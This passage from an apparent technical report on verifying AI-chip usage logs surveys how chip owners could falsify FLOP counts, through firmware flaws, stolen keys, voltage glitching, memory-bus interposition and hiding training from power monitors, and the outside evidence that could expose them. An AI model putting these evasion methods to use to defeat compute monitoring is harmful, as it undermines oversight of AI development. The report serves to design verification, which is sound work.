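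AMD sent a fix to computer manufacturers in December 2024, and the flaw became public in February 2025. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash, and a PSP update puts the new check in place before the CPU's cores can load a patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update is not enough and that each machine needs new start-up firmware from its manufacturer.

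A weak hash function would be even more damaging in the part of a chip that hashes the logging firmware. If the function were as weak as AMD's, an attacker could add a few meaningless bytes to the altered firmware in the DICE example to make its hash the approved 9c42 instead of e07d. DICE would then derive the approved firmware's signing key, and the verifier would not detect the change.

### NVIDIA's stolen certificates and its mining limiter

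In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and stole a large amount of internal data. The files it leaked included two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows drivers. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers with old signatures, and criminals soon used the keys to sign malware. There is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys for signing GPU firmware or certifying chips, which would have been far more useful for falsifying a log.

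Lapsus$ also demanded that NVIDIA remove its cryptocurrency-mining limiter, the closest precedent for restricting how people use their own GPUs. NVIDIA introduced the limiter in February 2021 on the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. The limiter detected Ethereum mining by its pattern of work and cut the mining speed roughly in half, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

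Within weeks, NVIDIA released a test driver that contained internal development code and turned the limiter off on some cards. The company withdrew the driver, but miners kept copies. NVIDIA released a revised limiter and extended it to other cards. Developers of mining software gradually recovered the lost speed, and in May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter's launch, the program NBMiner restored all of it.

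A usage meter would avoid one of the limiter's weaknesses, because it counts all operations and does not need to recognise what they are for. But the episode with the test driver could also happen to a logger. The driver was a genuine NVIDIA release, so checking NVIDIA's signature would not have stopped it. Miners could also see at once whether a trick had worked. A chip owner could too, because the signed entries pass through the owner's host, unless the chip encrypts them.

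### One false chip or a whole product line?

The table shows how these failures would affect a usage log if the failed component were the one protecting it. The row on stolen firmware keys assumes a more serious theft than the 2022 theft is known to have been.

| Failure | How many chips could sign false entries | Could a verifier notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw in approved firmware (Management Engine, PSP) | All chips with that version, possibly by running a program on each host | Not from the hash, because the firmware is on the approved list |
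| Stolen identity key (Epyc) | One for each stolen key, if the verifier keeps a register of chips | Only if the real chip also sends entries, so that two have the same sequence number |
| Flaw in the boot ROM (Tegra X1, CSME) | Every chip of that design that the owner can reach | Probably not, because the attacker's code runs before the chip measures its firmware |
| Weak signature check (AMD microcode) | The whole product line, with one forged patch | Yes, if the firmware measurement includes the patch and uses a sound hash |
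| Stolen key for signing firmware | The whole product line | Yes, if the verifier keeps its own list of hashes |
| Official release that disables a protection (mining limiter) | Every chip that installs it | Yes, if the verifier keeps its own list of hashes |

The need for physical access would slow an owner down less than it slows a thief. If a technician needed ten minutes to connect to each chip, 10,000 chips would take about 1,700 hours, or two months' work for five people. An owner who could exploit a flaw through software would need much less time.

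A verifier would also be exposed between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Google's researchers told AMD about the microcode flaw 131 days before they announced it. In that time, 10,000 chips working at the rate in the sample entry could do 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold. An agreement could require manufacturers to tell the verifier about flaws immediately, but if the verifier were a rival government, this would give it a way into unrepaired computers around the world.

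### Recovery after a break

A verifier can stop accepting a flawed firmware version, but an attacker who has already taken the signing key can keep using it. The chip needs a new key that the attacker cannot obtain. Intel's white paper describes how the CSME does this. The method relies on the chipset key, the master secret in the fuses, and on a security version number that Intel raises after a serious flaw. In simplified form, the chip calculates:

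provisioning key = HMAC(chipset key, label ‖ version number)

The recovery then goes as follows:

1. Intel releases repaired firmware and raises the version number, for example from 1 to 2.
2. The boot ROM checks the new firmware, calculates the provisioning key for version 2, and erases the chipset key before the firmware starts.
3. Intel's server sends the chip a new attestation key in a form that only firmware with the version 2 provisioning key can use.
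4. Intel revokes the old attestation key, or the whole group of keys to which it belongs.

An attacker who took over the version 1 firmware never had the chipset key, so they cannot calculate the provisioning key for version 2. But if they controlled the boot ROM, they could read the chipset key and calculate the provisioning keys for version 2 and every later version. Intel accepts that secure recovery is then no longer possible. DICE has the same limit, because anyone who knows a chip's unique device secret can combine it with the published hashes of approved firmware to calculate the signing key for each new version without running it.

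Caliptra's spare fuse slots could give a chip a new identity key if its factory secret had leaked but its boot ROM was sound. If the boot ROM was flawed, an attacker could also read the new data in the slots, and the only complete fix would be to replace the chip.

Until then, the verifier could trust the chip less without ignoring its log. Film and television companies face the same problem with PCs that play copy-protected video, because the machine's owner may be the attacker. Intel expected them to respond to the CSME flaw by sending affected PCs lower-quality video. A verifier could similarly count affected chips as running at their peak rate, or inspect them more often. Assuming the peak rate would penalize an honest owner for the manufacturer's mistake.

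Recovery also depends on someone rejecting machines that lack the fix. Unmitigated Risk's history of such breaks cites 2022 research that found vulnerable Intel machines still passing attestation as trusted months after the flaws became public. AMD makes enforcement easier by letting customers check the attestation report for the fix, as its bulletin on the microcode flaw explains. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, about a CPU flaw that researchers published in January 2026, lists the version values to look for. A verifier could reject any entry from a chip below the required version without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke anything.

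### How much the record predicts

Unmitigated Risk concludes from this history that hardware roots of trust have a shelf life. Monfared and colleagues point to repeated attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected environments, and see a persistent mismatch between the threats designers planned for and the adversaries they face. The record shows that large companies with experienced security teams make serious mistakes in these components, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes a list of the processors that researchers attacked without success.

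Published breaks also reflect where researchers look. Intel's and AMD's processors are cheap and easy to obtain, and the Switch attracted hobbyists who wanted to run their own software. One researcher, Ermolov, worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2026 Intel cases. Data-centre GPUs cost far more, and NVIDIA publishes little about their security processors, so a shorter list of known flaws might only mean that fewer people have looked. OpenTitan chips entered production only in 2025, which is too recent for a clean record to be strong evidence of security. AMD's weak signature check, for example, was in CPUs from 2017, but nobody reported it for seven years.

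The published record also leaves out flaws that their finders kept secret. More than one party independently found each of the two boot ROM flaws. Temkin released her work on the Tegra flaw early because another group had published its own findings. If unconnected groups can find the same mistake within months, a government laboratory could probably find it too, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

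Design differences suggest that a dedicated logger would be more secure than the CSME. Intel listed ten functions for the CSME, from remote management to copy protection, while a dedicated logger would have one. Less code should mean fewer mistakes, and designers have learned from earlier cases. But the CSME's boot ROM flaw came from a single filter that was off by default, and a small design could contain a similar mistake.

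The parties to an agreement can plan for security failures without knowing the precise failure rate. Suppose the agreement covers five chip designs for five years and breaks occur independently. If each design had a 3% chance of a serious break each year, the chance of at least one would be 53%. At 10% a year, it would be 93%. The parties would therefore need to decide in advance who can declare a design broken, how they will count its chips in the meantime, and who will pay to replace them.

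## What can an owner with physical access to the chip do?

A chip can fail even when its firmware and boot ROM contain no mistakes. Its circuits work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and temperature. Someone with physical access to the chip can push the circuits past those limits, open the package, or attach equipment to the wires around it.

### The main kinds of physical attack

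Fault injection means disturbing the chip to cause an error that helps the attacker. A circuit must finish each step before the next clock tick. A brief drop in voltage slows the circuit down, and an irregular clock pulse gives it less time, so either can cause it to store an unfinished result. The error might flip a bit or make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned firmware. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil can cause similar errors in one area of the chip without electrical contact. A laser can affect just a few transistors, but AI chips usually sit face down in their packages, so the attacker has to remove the cooler and aim the beam through the back of the silicon.

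Probing reads signals inside the chip. An attacker can touch the wires with fine needles or use optical probing, which shines infrared light on the transistors and measures how the reflection changes as they switch. Circuit editing uses a focused ion beam to cut wires inside the chip or add new ones. An attacker can also leave the chip intact and read the signals that travel between it and memory or other parts of the board.

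The table's figures for voltage faults and listening come from published experiments on CPUs. The other figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for a specialist laboratory, and attacking a large AI chip could take longer.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Skill | Time per chip | Risk of destroying the chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage or clock faults | $40–200 | Good knowledge of electronics | Hours to prepare, then minutes to an hour | Low |
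| Electromagnetic faults | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | The same, plus patience in finding the right spot | Hours to days | Low |
| Laser faults | Around $100,000 or more | Specialist | Days to weeks | Moderate |
| Listening on memory or board connections | €50 to $1,000 | Soldering and systems programming | Under an hour once the equipment works | Low |
| Needle or optical probing | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Specialist team | Weeks to months for a new design | High with needles, moderate with light |
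| Circuit editing | Around $1 million, or less to rent | Specialist team | Weeks to months for a new design, then perhaps a day | High |

O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that chipmakers need much the same tools to find faults in their own products. A country with a chip industry therefore already has laboratories with this equipment. However, Petrie points out that the smallest features on AI chips are now too fine for the most common ion beams to resolve.

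### Voltage faults on AMD's security processor

AMD's PSP starts from a boot ROM, which loads AMD's public key from flash memory and compares it with a hash stored in the ROM. The processor then uses that key to check its firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) disrupted this comparison by briefly lowering the processor's voltage, so the processor accepted their key instead of AMD's and ran firmware they had signed.

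The researchers tested one server CPU from each of AMD's first three Epyc generations (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). The main parts of their equipment were a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. After a failed attempt, the equipment restarted the machine and tried again, making about 1,100 attempts an hour. With the best settings, 0.129% of attempts succeeded on Zen 3 and 0.197% on Zen 1. At that rate of retrying, the average wait for a success was still only 46.5 minutes on Zen 3 and 13.5 minutes on Zen 1. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours.

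The attack exposed the secrets from which the PSP derives its attestation keys. After earlier key thefts, AMD had made the newest keys depend on the firmware's version number, so that an update would produce a new key. This did not help, because an attacker who can run their own firmware can also choose its version. On Zen 3, Buhren and Krachenfels derived valid keys for every possible version. As with the keys stolen in 2019, an attacker could use these keys to sign false reports about a different machine.

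They recommend deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, which would have defeated this form of the attack. A second fault might still disrupt the hashing or the step that blocks access to the device secret.

In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the same weakness to attack the firmware TPM on Zen 2 and Zen 3 PCs. The firmware TPM is a program on the PSP that protects other software's secrets, such as the keys for an encrypted disk. The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the team could attack a new device in two to three hours. Once they had a CPU's secret, they could repeat the attack in about 15 minutes by copying the flash memory again. AMD could not repair chips already sold, because a fix needs different circuits or a different boot ROM.

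The firmware TPM keeps its long-term data in a flash chip on the motherboard, encrypted and authenticated with keys derived from the CPU's secret. Jacob and colleagues were able to both read and change this data. A usage logger that stored its running total in external flash would have the same weakness. An owner who knew the secret could replace the total with a lower one, and the approved firmware would accept it as genuine.

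### Listening to server memory

Confidential computing on Intel and AMD server CPUs encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. In 2025, three attacks exploited a shortcut in that encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An eavesdropper cannot read the data but can recognise repeats. Signing software often looks up values in a table in an order that depends on the private key, so recognising which value it fetched can reveal the key.

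Intel took the shortcut deliberately, in order to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that an earlier version of Intel's SGX for client PCs avoided the shortcut but could protect only 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers. The server design also dropped protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old encrypted data back. If a logger kept its total in ordinary server memory, the owner could restore last week's figure without knowing any key.

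WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap used less than $1,000 of hardware and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could forge SGX attestation. The Battering RAM attack redirected memory accesses, so it could write to protected memory as well as read it. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the cost of the module used in the attack at less than €50.

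In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Previous work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. It could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel's protections require at least 16. But they also controlled the operating system, which let them route the important data through the monitored channel. A chip's owner likewise has physical access and control of the operating system.

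The team needed only one signing operation to extract an Intel key that certifies attestation keys, on a fully updated machine that Intel's checks rated as trusted. With this key, they could sign any report they liked for Intel's SGX or TDX. They also recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. Zen 5 has a newer feature that hides encrypted data from the host's software, but not from someone reading the signals on the wires.

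The attack undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation without compromising a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, and the forged Intel report made the two look valid together. Two applications then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected. The team did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip, and their equipment would not fit between an H100 and its main memory, because that memory is inside the GPU's package.

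TEE.fail does the most damage to a usage log when the logger runs on the host in a confidential virtual machine, because the owner could forge the CPU's report of what that machine was running. A logger inside the GPU would not depend on the CPU's keys. The verifier would still need its register of chips and a signed entry from each one, because otherwise the owner could use entries from one idle GPU to account for many busy ones.

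### "Out of scope"

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the vulnerabilities these attacks exploit. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) gave the same answer to WireTap and Battering RAM, and said it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer server CPUs as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change its position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on current CPUs.

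The manufacturers assume that a server sits in a guarded data centre whose operator keeps attackers away from the hardware. Many cloud customers can accept this because they mainly fear intruders, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to the manufacturers' assumption in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He describes protected environments as a way to separate the party that runs a chip from the party that controls the data, and argues that physical access is exactly the threat they should withstand.

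The assumption that physical security protects the chip fails completely when the chip's owner wants to falsify a log. The owner controls the guards, cameras and locked doors, which may also keep inspectors out. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. A verifier who followed this advice would conclude that the platform has no physical protection from its owner.

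After the TEE.fail attack, several blockchain services began to check that a CPU was in a recognised cloud data centre, or to accept only particular CPUs in places they considered secure. These measures help only if someone other than the adversary controls the building. Governments could arrange this by agreeing that both sides will control the entrance.

### A fault that only has to stop the count

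The attackers of AMD's and Intel's CPUs wanted a key or control of a processor. The owner of a metered chip may need much less, because a log is false if any work goes uncounted.

The simplest fault would change the stored total. The fixed-function meter described earlier adds one for every 2²⁰ FLOP, so after 30 days at the rate in the sample entry, its register would hold about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. The highest binary digit of that number stands for 2⁴⁹, so flipping that bit would erase 57% of the month's recorded work. But a lifetime total should never fall, so the next hourly entry would reveal the change.

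Suppressing the pulses would avoid that sudden drop but would be hard to sustain. At the same rate, the meter would receive about 380 million pulses a second. If it shared its power supply and clock with the tensor cores, disturbing it continuously would probably corrupt the arithmetic too. AMD's PSP was easier to isolate because on Epyc servers its supply voltage is separate from the main cores'. Designers should therefore not give a meter its own power supply. A continuous laser attack would be even less practical, because the attacker would have to remove the cooler from a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

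A fault with a lasting effect would be more useful to an owner. If trusted firmware configures the counters at start-up and then locks them, one fault during that process could leave them unlocked until the next reset. The owner could then change the settings from the host and make the counters undercount for weeks. The log might still reveal the attack, because it takes many restarts. On Zen 3, Buhren and Krachenfels needed an average of about 775 attempts per success with their best settings, so a reset counter that updated before the vulnerable step would record hundreds of restarts. Circuit editing could have a permanent effect, since cutting one wire might disconnect the chip-wide total.

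None of these experiments falsified a performance counter, and no AI chip is known to have a fixed-function FLOP meter that anyone could test. The AMD attacks show that an owner can take over a security processor, and a logger running there would sign whatever total the owner chose. A fault could also make a hardware counter miss work while the rest of the chip computed correctly. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, since faults flip bits and skip instructions in other circuits, and a magnet on a lorry's tachograph stops the pulses without affecting the signing key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with meters could cause inaccurate logs, but they report no experiment.

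In the AMD work, the closest thing to a counter was the firmware TPM's limit on PIN guesses. Windows permits one guess every ten minutes after 32 failures. Jacob and colleagues estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN could take 3.5 days on a separate TPM chip but only half a second on the broken firmware TPM, because the attacker could test PINs on another computer without raising the count of failures.

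### Defences and their limits

A fault sensor raises an alarm when it detects abnormal conditions. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another, though the patent does not show that any NVIDIA GPU contains the sensor. Intel has added detection circuits to its CSME. Some voltage drops may cause errors without triggering a given sensor, and a voltage sensor could miss a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. Authenticating the commands that set the voltage would not be enough either, because an attacker could replace the component that supplies it. Jacob and colleagues expect that hiding the relevant connections on the board would only delay an attack.

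Petrie suggests that a block that detects a voltage fault should reset its usage counter. In his off-switch, that counter holds the remaining allowance, so a reset stops the chip. But in a usage log, a reset would erase the evidence, so a meter should keep its total, record the alarm in the next entry, and let the verifier decide how to count the affected period.

Duplicated logic lets a chip detect an error by comparing two results. The meter could store its total twice, once normally and once with every bit inverted, so that changing one copy would break the match. Firmware can check the lock twice, and can represent "locked" and "unlocked" with numbers that differ in many bits. Buhren and Krachenfels consider such methods promising because they can help against more than voltage faults. These methods slow the firmware a little and only reduce the chance of a successful attack, since no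 model covers every possible fault. The copies should be some distance apart and work at slightly different times, or one pulse might affect both.

Petrie's thousands of independent security blocks take duplication much further, and the same idea could apply to metering. Each of the H100's 132 SMs could keep its own lifetime total, and the chip could report them all, which would add about a kilobyte to each log entry. An attacker who cut the wire to one SM's meter would then hide less than 1% of the chip's capacity, instead of all of it. The signing processor would still be a single target, so this design protects the counts better than the key.

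Meshes and enclosures are meant to keep an attacker out. A mesh is a layer of fine wires around the protected parts, and if someone breaks or moves a wire, the chip deletes its key. O'Gara and colleagues also describe filling an enclosure with radio waves and checking for changes in how they reflect. Another design derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so opening it destroys the key even when the power is off. Most other electronic sensors would need a battery to detect tampering during shipping and storage.

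Engineers developed much of the existing anti-tamper technology for smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat. An enclosure for an AI chip has to let hundreds of watts of heat escape without giving an attacker a way in, and it still has to let technicians replace broken parts. O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has tested existing methods extensively on high-performance AI chips.

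False alarms would also be a problem. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, 32,000 chips would have about 79 in 90 days. Each would leave an honest owner with a chip that could no longer sign, and the verifier would see a deletion that looked like the result of an attack. A tamper-evident seal would not disable the chip by mistake, but it is useful only if someone later examines it.

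### One chip or 32,000

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is large enough to show which attacks are practical at scale. Ninety days contain 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip the run needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

The attack on AMD's PCs took two and a half hours. If every chip in the cluster took as long, the work would take about 80,000 hours, or three months for 160 technicians. Separate equipment for every chip, at $195 a set, would cost about $6.3 million. At $30,000 a chip, the cluster itself would cost nearly $1 billion, so the price of the equipment would hardly deter anyone. The labour is also realistic for a state. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

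Secrecy would be harder because well over a hundred people would know about the fraud and inspectors would have thousands of altered boards to find. Circuit editing would be slower and riskier. If each chip took a day on an ion-beam machine and editing destroyed one in ten, an owner would need 88 machines running for a year and would lose about 3,200 chips.

However, the owner might not need to attack the whole cluster. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 35,400 chips over the same period. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, suppressing the logs of about 3,200 of them would bring the logged total down to the limit. Physical security at scale therefore protects much less well against small violations than against large ones.

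When machines share a key, an attacker needs to extract it only once. Secret, a blockchain network for private transactions, gave every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one machine, which exposed the whole network. If each chip in a logging scheme has its own registered key, the owner would have to steal 32,000 keys to cover every chip in the run.

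Even if each chip has unique keys, an owner can learn something from one chip that works on the rest. AMD encrypts the PSP's firmware for Zen 3, and Buhren and Krachenfels used their voltage attack to decrypt it and study how it worked. An owner could examine a logger's firmware the same way, and software might be able to exploit a flaw in it on every chip in the cluster. Destroying 100 chips in a laboratory to find that flaw would use up about 0.3% of the cluster.

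## What evidence from outside the chip can expose a false log?

An owner who has taken over a chip can make every field of a log entry consistent with the others, so the verifier needs evidence from instruments the owner does not control, such as an electricity meter or a tap on a network cable. These instruments rarely give a FLOP count, but they can narrow the range of possible counts.

### Electricity

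A chip that does more work than it logs should draw more power than the logged work requires, but the energy per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested A100s, the generation before the H100. Multiplying 8-bit integers that were all zero took 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to switch many transistors took 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much.

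An owner can therefore run the declared work on values that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. The researchers demonstrated this with two runs that did the same declared 16-bit work and used the same energy, although one also did hidden 8-bit operations equal to 41% of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The declared work used 21.6% of capacity, so a log of only that work would have included about a third of the operations in the run with hidden work.

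They also derived an upper limit on hidden work. In simplified form, the energy leaves room for:

hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The table gives the worst case for an A100, as a multiple of its 16-bit capacity. The rows are cumulative, and the last column applies the formula to a chip whose log shows 40% of peak.

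| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, worst case | Largest possible real total, if the log shows 40% of peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power drawn, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.8 times the logged total |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 | 1.7 times |
| That hidden work costs as much energy as two 8-bit language-model blocks they tested | 0.071 | 1.15 times |
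| That the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.12 times |

If these figures held for the H100, the earlier log that showed a tenth of the real work would narrowly fail even the first check. With logged work at 4% of peak, that check could miss hidden work of up to 34% of peak, but the chip's hidden work was 36% of peak.

The results in the lower rows are hard to achieve. Running the work again helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage changes with it. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock from outside, and without the clock speed the worst case stays at about 1. The energy readings also came from the A100's own counter. An outside meter would include the energy used by power conversion and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty.

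*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder check, in which the verifier meters how long each chip was active and compares this with how long the logged work should have taken at good efficiency. At 50% of peak, which AI training commonly reaches, an H100 needs 48 minutes for the sample entry's 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the log showed only a tenth of that FLOP count, it would explain just five minutes of an active hour. But honest utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so an inefficient but honest operator could have the same gap.

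### The rhythm of training

Power readings can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on such a building. With two or more readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

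They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, training this way needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. However, the power data came from a model of a data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger the alarm. Ansari had noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and a simulated rate only partly addresses that.

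In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of a single H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, some only about five seconds long, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

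The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples in that recording. The detector then missed all the training in one test, where training and permitted work shared the GPU, and still raised no alarm on honest work. An owner who secretly ran 90 seconds of training while inspectors were calibrating their equipment could make the detector miss later training.

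Both methods would reveal that a chip logged as idle for an hour was actually training a model, but they would not reveal that an owner who declared the training had logged only a tenth of its FLOP.

Monitoring electricity use can also reveal chips missing from the verifier's register. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW, about as much as 20 American homes. Readings from meters along a power line should add up to the reading at its head, so a persistent difference points to an unmetered load. A small cluster behind a factory's meter would be much harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding one would take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out.

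### Network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps would send the verifier hashes of all the traffic, and the owner would keep the data. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the owner to produce the matching data and show which declared work it came from.

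Records of outgoing network traffic could contradict the log of an owner who secretly trained a model and then sent it off-site over the network. They would miss work of any size if its results stayed in the building or were carried out on a disk.

Taps between the chips would reveal more about the amount of computation. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights after each step. A model with 200 billion parameters that processes 4 million tokens per step needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. If the taps recorded 2.1 million exchanges, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and a log showing 10²⁴ would be false. But the corrections are the same size however many tokens went into them. An owner who declared 4 million tokens per step and used 8 million could hide half the compute from anyone who only counted exchanges.

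*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups would exchange updates too slowly for a large training run. Newer training methods make this less effective because the groups exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that a limit of 25 gigabits per second would do little to stop an evader, except with the smallest groups.

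### Memory and neighbouring chips

A model has to be in the chip's memory while the chip trains or runs it. Full memory would contradict a log that showed an empty, idle chip, but it would not reveal a false FLOP count, because the same model takes up the same space whether the chip works for a minute or an hour.

Keeping memory occupied is also a weak limit on large clusters. Suppose the verifier fills 60 GB of each H100's 80 GB with its own data. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model needs 3.2 TB. The owner could spread that over the 20 GB left on each of 160 chips, with some more chips for intermediate results.

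Comparing the logs of chips that worked on the same job can also expose a false one. If 1,024 chips divided a training run equally, their counts should be nearly identical, and a chip that logged a tenth of the others' total would stand out. The comparison is less precise when the work is uneven, as in models that send each token to only some of their parts. It fails if the owner falsifies every chip's count by the same factor, however large. The owner could also falsify the counts of one group of chips and claim that they had been working on something else, unless a network tap showed which chips had exchanged data.

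### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues time how quickly a GPU solves puzzles, since a GPU busy with other work should take longer. They tested four kinds of puzzle on the H100 and the T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU.

| Challenge | What the GPU must do | GPU | Effect of a language model running at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | T4 | Slower answers, more so with a 7-billion-parameter model than a 1.1-billion one |
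| Sequential delay function | Square a large number repeatedly, where each step needs the previous result | T4 | Slower answers, especially when the model used the general arithmetic units |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices of 32,768 rows and columns until a result meets a target | H100 | Slower answers, more so with larger models |
| Memory residency | Hash randomly chosen parts of a 60 GB block of random data that should be in the GPU's memory | H100 | A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block into the host's memory, and answers came visibly later |

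The memory test gave the clearest result. When no competing model was running, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host's memory than if it was in the GPU's. The two sets of times were still distinguishable when a remote machine sent the challenge.

Solving times for hash puzzles depend much more on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Even after 400 puzzles, the average is uncertain by about 5%, so a 10% slowdown would be hard to recognise. The matrix puzzles have the same drawback. The sequential function's times are steadier and rise almost in proportion to the number of steps.

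To measure the overhead, the researchers ran language models for ten minutes under each method. The first three methods ran continuously, used noticeably more power and memory, and slowed the models. The memory test ran at random moments, on average once a minute, and had a negligible effect on power and speed but permanently occupied most of the GPU's memory.

The researchers present the timings as indicators, "not designed to deliver cryptographic proof of correct execution", and they set no formal thresholds and report no error rates. A late answer could contradict a log entry that showed an idle chip, but it would not show how many FLOP were missing. An owner could also pause hidden work while answering an occasional compute puzzle. The paper's method for recognising a GPU model from small rounding differences cannot tell two H100s apart, so an idle H100 might answer for a busy one.

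### An open collection of GPU readings

Power checks and timed challenges need reference data from chips doing known work. Under a proposal from September 2026, publicly funded computing centres would start collecting this data in an open observatory. They would publish readings of power, clock speed, temperature and memory use from their GPUs, labelled with the work the GPUs were doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and trained the open model Apertus, could go first. Network, power and electromagnetic measurements would follow.

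The proposal acknowledges that owners can forge today's counters or replay old readings, and that the operators who volunteer are not the ones causing concern. It aims to give researchers data for testing detectors. A published reply welcomed it as a way to try out verification methods before an agreement needs them, but did not address the risk of contaminated data. Kimpson's experiment suggests this risk is serious, because a contributor could mislabel a few minutes of training and weaken every detector that relied on the archive.

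### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can also examine a random sample of the chips, as Shavit proposed. Ansari, like CNAS, would settle for chips that show signs of tampering. If a fraction *p* of the chips have been altered and inspectors recognise an alteration with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

Suppose the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors examine 300.

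| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Sample needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising each altered chip. An owner would more likely alter them all by the same method. If there were a 50% chance that inspectors could not detect that method at all, a sample of 300 chips would reveal the tampering only 48% of the time, and no sample could do better than 50%. Inspectors should therefore use several kinds of examination instead of repeating one on more chips.

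Inspecting a sample of chips works best against widespread physical tampering. To reduce the reported total for the run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier to its limit, the owner had to falsify about 9% of the logs. If that meant altering 9% of the chips, 32 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. Inspectors would need 65 if they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined. If the owner used a stolen key or a software flaw instead, there might be no physical evidence to find.

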